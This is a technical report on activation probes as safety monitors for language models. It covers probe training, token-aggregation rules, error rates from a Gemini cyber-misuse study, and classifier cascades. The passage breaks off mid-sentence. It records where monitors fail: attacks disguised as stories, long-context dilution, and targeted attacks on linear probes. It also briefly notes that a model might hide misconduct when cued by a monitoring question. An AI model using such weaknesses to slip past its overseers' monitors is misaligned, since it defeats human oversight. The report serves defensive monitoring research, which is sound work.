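# System-side activation monitors for language models: probes, cascades and guardrails that decide outside the model

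## What a system-side activation monitor is

A system-side activation monitor is a safeguard for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. As a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A small classifier, called a probe, turns some of these numbers into a score. Software outside the model then uses the score, which the model never receives, to decide whether to let the exchange continue, examine it more closely or stop it.

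Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) want a second layer because, as they point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, current training methods do not withstand determined attackers. Misuse by the user is only one target of these monitors. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) also lists monitors for prompt injection (instructions hidden by an attacker in a document or web page the model will process) and for deceptive behaviour by the model.

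### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to carry out an SQL injection, an attack on a website's database. The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model's layers then recompute this vector one after another, each using information from the earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation at that layer. By the middle layers, the activation for "injection" reflects the preceding words, so it differs between a question about databases and one about vaccines.

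The top of the layer stack produces the model's reply one token at a time, and the monitor copies activations from one or more layers. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

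The simplest probe is a linear one. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the bias. Training sets w and b using labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and does not change the language model. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the products are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 1.1. Adding the bias gives 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65.

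The monitor scores each token separately, so it needs an aggregation rule to combine the token scores into a single score for the text. The simplest rule averages the weighted sums over all tokens and then applies the sigmoid.

Software outside the model then compares the probe's score with a threshold that the operator fixed beforehand. If the threshold is 0.6, a score of 0.55 lets the conversation continue, while a score of 0.65 raises a flag. The system may then block the reply or pass the conversation to a larger and slower classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade. The probe and this decision rule together make up the activation monitor.

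The comparison can happen at different times. Kramár and colleagues screen only the user's input, so their monitor can act before the model answers. Cunningham and colleagues score every token as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Scoring every token creates many chances for a false alarm, since a single score that crosses the threshold is enough to trigger one. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) therefore calibrates its thresholds on the highest score in each safe response rather than the average.

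### What the error rates measure

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. For example, if three harmful conversations score 0.90, 0.65 and 0.40, and four harmless ones score 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 flags one of the four harmless conversations and misses one of the three harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 25% and its false negative rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the monitor then misses two of the three harmful conversations.

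Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful conversation scores higher in ten of the twelve such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

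A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of its targets when false alarms are kept rare. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical advice. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data quite unlike their training set. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model in the same comparison caught 55%, so low recall at this false-positive rate was not limited to probes.

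False positive rates also depend on which harmless cases are counted. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but, at the same threshold, 6.71% of innocent questions about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked.

### Why the probe costs so little

The model has to compute its activations anyway to reply, so the monitor adds only the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion. These figures are rough, but the second is about 20,000 times the first, so the probe would still need far less computation even if the estimates were off by a wide margin. A separate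 monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving each request, according to Kramár and colleagues.

Probes are also tiny. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, one weight for each entry in a vector of 5,376 numbers plus a bias. In the paper's preliminary experiments, its activation probes outperformed several commercial language models used as monitors, including GPT-4o mini, which has around 8 billion parameters by the paper's guess.

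So small a classifier can compete because the language model has already put the information it needs into a usable form. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observe that a layer cannot contain more information about an input than the input did, but it can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can pick it out. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the same image. The bytes contain all the information in the photograph, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them.

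Only whoever runs the model can save computation this way, because a firm that rents access to a closed model cannot read its activations. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* describes a workaround for teams whose code comes from a closed AI agent. The team runs a second, open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to review the code, and puts the probe on that reviewer. The probe itself still adds little computation, but the team has to run the reviewer as well.

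### Text classifiers, and asking the model

The older way to monitor a conversation is with a text classifier, a separate language model that judges from the text alone. Kramár and colleagues prompt theirs with fixed instructions and the conversation, then extract a verdict from the reply. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tune some by replacing the part of the model that predicts the next token with a linear classifier and retraining the whole model. A text classifier has the advantage of working with any model, including closed ones, while a probe works only with the model and layer that supplied its training data, so a new model needs a new probe.

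Probes and text classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, which is a good part of the reason to use both. Cunningham and colleagues ranked a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) by the scores of a probe and of two text classifiers. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the better text classifier's, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

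An alternative to using a probe is to ask the model whether the conversation looks harmful. The answer would be more generated text, and an attacker may already have manipulated the model producing it. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) argues that probes are more reliable here because a model's internal representations would be harder for it to fake than its output. The paper also acknowledges that probes often lose their accuracy advantage when the data differ even slightly from their training data.

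Experiments that directly compare probes with prompting have had mixed results. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting. McKenzie and colleagues at first found the reverse. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to rate conversations worked better than a probe on its activations, and the probe pulled ahead only after they added examples from the test domains to its training data. They attribute the disagreement to the effort they spent tuning the prompts and to a wider gap between their probes' synthetic training data and real conversations. That seems plausible, and it means that neither method is better by default. Tillman and Mossing also combined the two methods by asking the model a question and then probing its activations instead of relying on its answer.

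### Where a reading can go

The probe's calculation is the same whoever receives the result. In a system-side design, the result goes to outside software, as in the request above. The developer can instead put it in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words, or offer the probe as a tool, a function that the model can call. This report calls these last two designs model-side access because they give the model access to its own reading.

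*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a system that writes a probe's reading into the model's context. A linear probe estimates the probability that a question requires an external tool, and software compares this with a threshold, just as a misuse monitor would. The software then writes the first sentence of the model's reply, which is "I can solve this directly without using a tool" if the probability is below the threshold and says the model will use one if it is above. The model writes the rest and can still change course, so the reading works as a suggestion.

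*PaaT* ("Probe as a Tool") covers the remaining case. It is a framework for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. It lets an agent call a probe partway through a task to check its own confidence or how likely it is to refuse. In the paper's experiments, the same signal could help or harm depending on how it reached the model, so the paper treats the method of delivery as a separate safety question. A system-side monitor avoids that uncertainty because its block takes effect regardless of how the model would have interpreted the score.

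### Origins

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image classifier to see how well that layer's activations predicted what was in the picture. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and took care that the measurements did not influence the network. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. They also found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random, untrained layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the network never learned to represent, which is a reason to interpret probes cautiously.

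Probes were used first as instruments and later as safeguards. In 2024 *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposed simple probes as an alternative to the text classifiers that then guarded most deployed models. It reported that probes matched strong text classifiers on accuracy, low false positive rates and generalisation to new data, resisted attacks better, and made errors that were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. The later comparison by Cunningham and colleagues points the same way on errors, although it shows weaker correlation rather than independence. The claim about attacks needs more qualification, because McKenzie and colleagues warn that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes, and cite this as a reason not to rest a critical decision on a single probe.

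In 2025 the work turned towards screening for misuse at scale. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes caught jailbreaks about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues published their high-stakes probes the same year. By early 2026 Anthropic and Google had described probes built for their own products, Claude and Gemini. The Google team's main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

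## Training a probe and combining its token scores

The probes that failed on very long prompts could detect most attacks in short ones. The failures arose when the probes combined many token scores into one. The rule for combining scores is part of the training procedure, which starts with deciding what the probe should detect.

### Defining the target and collecting examples

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because a request to attack a website can share most of its words with a request to defend one. Written rules make the boundary clearer. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a policy on chemical weapons into separate rules, each covering one prohibition or guideline. They suspect that vague definitions reduce accuracy, because their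 method no longer outperformed the others on a set of high-stakes conversations whose definition they call broad and loosely specified. Those conversations were also about a tenth as long as the ones on weapons, so either difference could explain the result.

The developer then collects texts that the probe should flag (positives) and texts that it should let through (negatives). Most negatives are everyday requests. Others are hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble the positives, such as a programmer's request to check code for weaknesses or a security student's question. Without hard negatives, a probe could do well in training by responding to the subject of computer security instead of the intent to attack.

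In the Gemini study, cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives, while the everyday requests came partly from user traffic with personal information removed. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 everyday prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, for a total of 3,175 examples. According to the paper, the probes trained on hard negatives, but its count does not list these separately.

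A language model can write training examples when real ones are scarce. He et al. used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without the usual constraints on harmful answers. They combined each rule with a persona (expert or amateur) and a situation, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, the model wrote one harmful request and, as a hard negative, one harmless scientific question on a related topic.

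Synthetic examples can contain words that give away their label. McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove such examples by discarding texts that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. Adding as few as 32 examples from the test domains improved their probe.

### Recording activations and choosing a layer

The developer next runs the language model on every training text and saves the activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping them on disk when the probe uses a single layer, because the developer can then try many probe designs without running the language model again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probe uses every layer of Claude, advise generating the activations afresh during training, because storage grows with the number of layers. Storage also grows with the length of the text. In Gemma 3 27B, an activation has 5,376 numbers, so at two bytes per number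 a prompt of one million tokens fills about 10.8 gigabytes at one layer.

Published probes mostly use middle or later layers, but the best depth varies. Tillman and Mossing tested several evenly spaced layers of GPT-4o and got the best results about 75% of the way up, while the Gemini probes use a layer halfway up. The layer should be chosen using examples that the probe did not train on, and near-copies of training examples can spoil that separation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, therefore holds out whole problems at a time, so that two versions of the same problem never fall on opposite sides of the split. It chooses the layer under the same restriction.

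A developer can also choose which numbers to take from a layer. Inside each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the result. Both add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which most probes read. He et al. got better results by reading the two outputs separately. On requests about chemical weapons, probes on the MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 12% for Llama 3.1, 6.6% for Qwen3 and 10.9% for Gemma 2. These figures are for log-space AUROC, which gives extra weight to performance at low false positive rates. On biological weapons, the gains were 1.5% to 3.6%, and attention outputs worked best for two of the three models. The residual stream is a convenient default, but a developer should test it against the alternatives.

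### Fitting the weights and selecting a seed

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one text it is

loss = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probe's score for the whole text after the sigmoid. A score of 0.65 gives a loss of 0.43 if the text is harmful and 1.05 if it is harmless. Confident mistakes cost much more, so a harmless text with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. An optimiser, a program that changes the weights in small steps, lowers the total loss over the training set. Kramár and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 steps and used every training example at each step.

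Each training text has one label for the whole text, so nobody has to mark which tokens are harmful. The loss compares this label with the combined token score, so the probe's weights adapt to the aggregation rule used in training. A developer can still use a different rule after training, as in several designs from the Gemini study.

Most probes in that study are a little larger than a linear probe. They pass each activation through a two-layer network, 100 units wide, before scoring it. The network's starting weights are random, set by a number called the seed, and different seeds lead to different probes. The team trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on the validation data, a set of examples reserved for such choices.

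Choosing a seed this way lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the median gain across designs was only 0.3 points. For one linear design, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test error than the median seed, 8.6% against 8.4%. The choice of design mattered far more than the choice of seed. With the median seed for each, the mean-aggregated linear probe had an error of 6.4% and the best design 2.5%. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, which suggests that validation results predicted test results imperfectly. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the scores of three seeds.

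### Prompting the model first, or changing the features

So far the probe has used only activations that the model computes in normal operation. Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, tested two ways to improve these activations with extra computation, one done for each conversation and the other done in advance.

In prompted probing, software appends a question to the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and asks the model to answer yes or no. The probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at that token.

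The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single recognisable idea. The autoencoder in this study had about 512,000 features, of which around 64 were active on a typical token. Tillman and Mossing recorded each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on those. The probe is still small, but it depends on an autoencoder trained on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion more from chat conversations.

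They compared both methods with a plain probe on the last token, and with the model's own yes-or-no answer, on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions, and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The harassment and violence tasks used a set of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled.

Prompted probing did best overall when training examples were scarce. With more examples, the sparse-autoencoder probe usually reached about the same accuracy. Plain probing needed the most data, but with enough, even it could be more accurate than the model's own answer. Probes had their largest advantage over asking the model on wrong factual answers, where all the probing methods did much better. Film reviews were an exception, in that the sparse-autoencoder probe trailed the last-token methods when data were scarce. This was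 probably because the model had gathered the review's sentiment at the last token and the other tokens added mostly noise.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. They used two tasks for each shift. Prompted probing generalised at least as well as plain probing in all four comparisons. The sparse-autoencoder probe did worse than plain probing in two. Combining prompting with the autoencoder brought little further benefit.

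Prompted probing is more accurate than plain probing, but the model has to process the conversation a second time with the question attached, which removes much of the computational saving that makes probes attractive for system-side monitoring. An operator running several monitors can reduce the extra work by putting each question after the text, so that the monitors share the computation on the text and differ only in the last few tokens. Putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as also introducing the task at the start. The monitoring question, which plain probing doesn't add, could also cue a model to hide its own misconduct if it were inclined to do so.

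Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing when the operator can run extra computation at inference, and sparse-autoencoder probing when the operator can only add training. Plain probing remains reasonable when neither is possible. The evidence for this advice is limited. The harassment and violence tests had 522 passages each, the researchers put little effort into improving the prompts, and they did not let the model reason before answering. They also did not compare their probes with a model fine-tuned for each task, though they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best results in an informal comparison.

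### Five rules for combining token scores

A probe that reads only the last token needs no aggregation rule, but its accuracy depends on how much of the evidence from earlier tokens is present in that token's activation. Tillman and Mossing found that using the last token worked much better than averaging over all tokens, while McKenzie and colleagues found that it performed consistently poorly. Most misuse probes therefore use all the token scores. In the formulas below, x_j is the activation of token j, w is the probe's weight vector, n is the number of tokens, and f is the score before the bias is added and the sigmoid applied.

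The mean gives every token the same influence:

f = (1/n) · Σ_j (w · x_j)

The exponential moving average keeps a running score that favours recent tokens, and then takes its highest value:

E_0 = 0, E_j = α(w · x_j) + (1 − α)E_(j−1), f = max_j E_j

The Gemini study used α = 0.5, so the newest token counts for half of the running score, the token before it for a quarter, and so on. The developer trains the probe with the ordinary mean and applies the moving average only when the probe is in use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule to help probes with long texts.

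An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It first passes each activation through the small network described above, which gives a new vector y_j = MLP(x_j). One or more heads then score the text, each with a query vector q_h that sets the weight of a token and a value vector v_h that sets its score:

f = Σ_h [Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j)(v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j)]

Even for a long text, the software can update the average as each token arrives, without recomputing it from scratch. If A is the current average for one head, the new average is A + β(v − A), where v is the new token's score and β is its share of the total weight so far. The software only needs to store two numbers per head, the average and the logarithm of the total weight.

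MultiMax, a rule that Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the single highest token score for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Their other new rule, the maximum of rolling means, stands between attention and MultiMax. It computes an attention-weighted average inside a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average. For one head and a window of k tokens,

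f = max_t [Σ_(j=t−k+1..t) a_j v_j / Σ_(j=t−k+1..t) a_j]

where a_j = exp(q · y_j) and v_j = v · y_j. The study used ten heads and windows of ten tokens. McKenzie and colleagues had already tried a version with plain averages, although on their own test sets the mean and attention rules beat both rules based on a maximum.

### One harmful passage in a long text

A small example shows why the rules give such different results. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Ten adjacent tokens contain a harmful request and score +5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The mean is

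(10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94

With a bias of zero, the sigmoid turns this into 0.28, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 lets the prompt through. The best ten-token window covers exactly the harmful request and averages +5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.99. The moving average with α = 0.5 reaches 4.99 by the tenth harmful token, and the maximum is 5. The width of the window matters because the best 40-token window would include 30 harmless tokens and average only +0.5.

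With attention, the score depends on the weights. If every token has the same weight, the score is −0.94, the same as the mean. If each harmful token has 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the score rises to just above zero. In a prompt of one million tokens, the same ten harmful tokens with 20 times the weight raise the score only from −1 to −0.999. Each would need about 20,000 times the weight of a harmless token to bring the score to zero. Training only on short texts does not push a probe to learn weights that extreme.

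Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely on long harmless text, because each additional token can raise the maximum but not lower it. Suppose a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, while one of a million tokens is almost certain to cause one. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, so the actual probabilities will differ, but the risk still grows with length.

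When scores are averaged over a window, one stray token is no longer enough to trigger a flag. For example, one token at +5 and nine at −1 average −0.4. A harmless passage can still score highly if it has several alarming words close together, as may happen when biologists discuss a dangerous pathogen.

He and colleagues address this by averaging the K highest windows instead of using only the best one:

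f = (1/K) · (sum of the K highest window averages)

They use eight windows of 16 tokens each. During training, they also penalize uneven scores among the suspicious windows in a harmless conversation, to discourage isolated spikes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, they report a 35.55% improvement in the share of harmful conversations caught, compared with earlier probes that score a reply as the model writes it.

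In tests on chemical weapons by He and colleagues, averaging the top windows did modestly better than the softmax-weighted loss that Anthropic uses for streamed replies. It raised log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 from 78.9% (standard deviation 1.1 points) to 81.0% (2.8 points), and the penalty brought it to 81.7%. The rule is less strict than it sounds because the windows overlap. A single extreme token lies in up to 16 of them and could account for all eight top windows on its own. The researchers acknowledge that their probe still does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

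### The Gemini study

The fullest comparison of aggregation rules is the January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, but it covers only cyber misuse in users' prompts. The team compared its probes with three Gemini models used as text classifiers. Eight alternative sets of instructions did not clearly improve the classifiers.

The team tested each monitor on nine sets of prompts, and made every test set differ from the training and validation data in some way. For example, the everyday test prompts were all about coding, a topic absent from the everyday validation prompts. No prompt appeared in more than one split. The probes did not train on long prompts, known jailbreaks, or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to disguise their purpose.

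To make the long attacks, the team combined a harmful request with whole code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts were built similarly, but with ordinary coding questions. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

The table gives the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. "Rolling" is the maximum-of-rolling-means probe that the team chose for further experiments.

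| Test set | In training | In validation | Mean linear | Attention | Rolling | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday short prompts flagged | yes | yes | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Everyday long prompts flagged | no | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | yes | no | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | yes | no | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
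| Short attacks missed | yes | yes | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | yes | no | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attacks missed | no | no | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | no | no | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | no | no | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | | | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

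#### How the weighted error works

The last row combines the nine rates into one number. The team weighted false alarms on everyday prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on hard negatives at 2. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a low false alarm rate on everyday prompts would affect many innocent users. The team gave hard negatives the lowest weight because it considered an occasional flag on a cybersecurity question acceptable. It used the same weights on the validation data to set each probe's threshold.

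The published totals match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each group. For Flash, the averages are 0.5% for everyday prompts, 11.5% for missed attacks and 16.9% for hard negatives:

(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57 = 2.04%

A weighted error of about 2% can therefore hide large failures. The rolling probe had a weighted error of 2.64% even though it missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks and about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

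#### Long prompts

The results on long attacks match the worked example. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks but only 13.69% of short ones, and the attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks but only 9.98% of short ones. The rolling probe missed 3.03% of long attacks. None of the three had trained on long prompts, so a better aggregation rule was enough to fix most of this failure.

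The rolling probe also missed fewer long attacks than Flash, which missed 6.06%, but the difference may be only a few prompts. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its test split, but it also describes removing prompts that overlapped with the training data, which left 436. The four miss rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231. If the test set contained 231 long attacks, the rolling probe missed 7, Flash missed 14 and the attention probe missed 203. The gap between the two probes is too large for uncertainty about the size of the test set to change which did better.

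Rules based on a maximum caught the long attacks too, but several of them also flagged many harmless prompts. A probe trained with attention and then switched to MultiMax in use missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of them. The moving average missed 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts and 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling probe flagged only 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

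In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is the dilution the paper describes elsewhere. Yet at one point the paper justifies replacing attention with a maximum by saying that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

Training on long prompts is another solution. An attention probe with long prompts in its training data missed 1.34% of the long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the rolling probe's. It cost 22 times as much to train. The activations did not fit in the memory of the team's processors, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. The cost matters most to a team that wants to try many designs, because the team pays it again for each one.

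#### Searching for a design automatically

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs that the team kept for comparison used rules resembling MultiMax. The final design records both the lowest and highest values of each learned feature, and had a weighted error of 2.53%.

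AlphaEvolve's final probe was trained on short prompts and a few multi-turn ones, but the validation score that guided the search included some long-context data. The rolling probe's result is therefore stronger evidence that a design can handle long prompts without using long-context data in its development. Some of the apparent progress during the search was also luck, because certain random seeds happened to score well on validation.

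#### Probes against language models

In the paper's results table, a probe trained with rolling windows and switched to MultiMax in use has a weighted error of 2.50%. That is better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%) but worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%). These figures conflict with the paper's text, according to which this probe outperformed all the language models.

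Flash's lead over this probe comes almost entirely from everyday prompts. On average, Flash missed 11.5% of attacks and the probe missed 11.7%, and the probe raised fewer false alarms on hard negatives. But the probe flagged 1.85% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 0.7% for Flash, and the weight of 50 magnifies that difference.

The order changes when missed attacks carry less weight. In an earlier version of the work, the team gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5. On that measure, the selected rolling probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe achieves this by flagging less, and it misses 69.61% of the rewritten attacks. Part of its advantage comes from its threshold, which the team can adjust to suit the weights, while the prompted models only return a verdict. The team abandoned this weighting because it produced too many missed attacks.

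The error bars are too wide for either ranking to be reliable. For the probes, they show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 seeds and again picked the best. For Flash, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, which also affects the probes but isn't included in their error bars. The team advises caution about the order of the leading methods. It preferred the rolling probe with a weighted error of 2.64% to the version with 2.50% because the 2.64% probe had much smaller error bars.

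Comparisons among the probes are more reliable. The team repeatedly resampled its 100 seeds, and the selected rolling probe outperformed the mean linear probe in every resample and the attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It outperformed the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, which is close to chance.

However, the linear probes may have been at a disadvantage because the team had tuned its training settings for larger probes. When the team repeated its comparison on public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a standard logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear classifier, reached 0.95. The team attributes the gap to those settings. Better settings might also have improved the linear probe on short prompts in the main study, but they would not have removed the dilution from averaging over a million tokens.

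On those public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same sources, the ordinary attention probe had the highest median AUROC, 0.983 compared with 0.979 for the rolling probe. The difference is small, but it suggests that the rolling rule is worth using mainly when a monitor must process texts much longer than those in its training data.

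## Adding a second, larger classifier

In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed more of the rewritten attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but Flash flagged more of the innocent questions about cybersecurity. Using both could correct some errors, but running Flash on every prompt would lose the compute savings of the probe. A cascade keeps most of those savings by sending only some cases to the larger classifier, a step called escalation. Its performance depends heavily on the rule that decides which cases to escalate.

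### Three escalation rules

The simplest rule is to escalate every case that the probe scores above a threshold. The larger classifier makes the final decision on those cases, and the probe alone clears the others. Anthropic's cascade for Claude works this way.

Kramár and colleagues define a second escalation rule with two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold is flagged, and one that scores in between goes to Flash for a decision.

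The third rule comes from McKenzie and colleagues. The software ranks a batch of cases by probe score and escalates a fixed percentage on either side of the median. Each escalated case gets the average of the probe's and classifier's scores, while the others keep the probe's score. They centred the rule on the median because their probes tended to underestimate the stakes, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the point of greatest uncertainty. A live system could estimate the median from its most recent scores.

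Suppose five requests score 0.02, 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.97. The first rule uses a threshold of 0.5, the second uses a band from 0.4 to 0.9, and the third escalates the middle 60%, or three of the five.

| Probe score | Above 0.5 | Band 0.4 to 0.9 | Middle 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | probe passes it | probe passes it | probe passes it |
| 0.30 | probe passes it | probe passes it | escalate |
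| 0.55 | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| 0.80 | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| 0.97 | escalate | probe flags it | probe flags it |

The rules treat two requests differently. If the request at 0.97 is harmless, only the first rule lets the larger classifier clear it. If the request at 0.30 is harmful, only the third rule lets the classifier catch it, and only if the classifier's score is high enough to bring the average above the threshold. If the system flags averages above 0.5, a classifier score of 0.90 is enough, because it brings the average to 0.60. A score of 0.65 brings the average to only 0.475, so the request passes even though the classifier's own score is above 0.5.

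### What a cascade costs

Every case incurs the cost of the probe, and the escalated cases also incur the cost of the classifier. If c_p is the probe's cost per case, c_l the classifier's, and α the share of cases escalated, the average cost per case is

cost = c_p + α · c_l

A probe uses almost no compute compared with a language model, so a cascade that escalates 5% of cases to a language-model classifier uses about 5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on every case. This assumes that the escalated cases are of average length, since a language model uses more compute on longer text.

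*StepShield* (2026) applies the formula to monitoring AI agents, using a set of fixed text patterns as the first stage instead of a probe and counting that stage as free. The first stage assigns a confidence to each step an agent takes, and software escalates the steps between 0.40 and 0.80 to a language model that costs $0.0003 per step. In the test set, 25.8% of steps fell in that band, so a thousand steps cost about 8 cents instead of the 30 cents needed to send them all to the language model, a saving of 74.2%.

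The third rule fixes α in advance, which makes the cost predictable. Under the first rule, α depends on the traffic. If π is the share of harmful cases, m_p the probe's miss rate and f_p its false positive rate, then

α = π(1 − m_p) + (1 − π)f_p

When attacks are rare, the first term is tiny and α, the share of requests escalated, is close to the probe's false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and the probe catches 90% of the harmful ones while flagging 5% of the rest. It escalates 900 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 5.1% of all requests. Nearly all of the money spent on the second classifier therefore goes to checking harmless requests.

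### Cases that the second classifier never sees

In the same example, the probe passes 100 harmful requests. The second classifier never sees them, so it cannot recover them however good it is. It also makes mistakes of its own. If it misses a share m_c of the harmful cases that reach it and flags a share f_c of the harmless ones, the whole system has these error rates:

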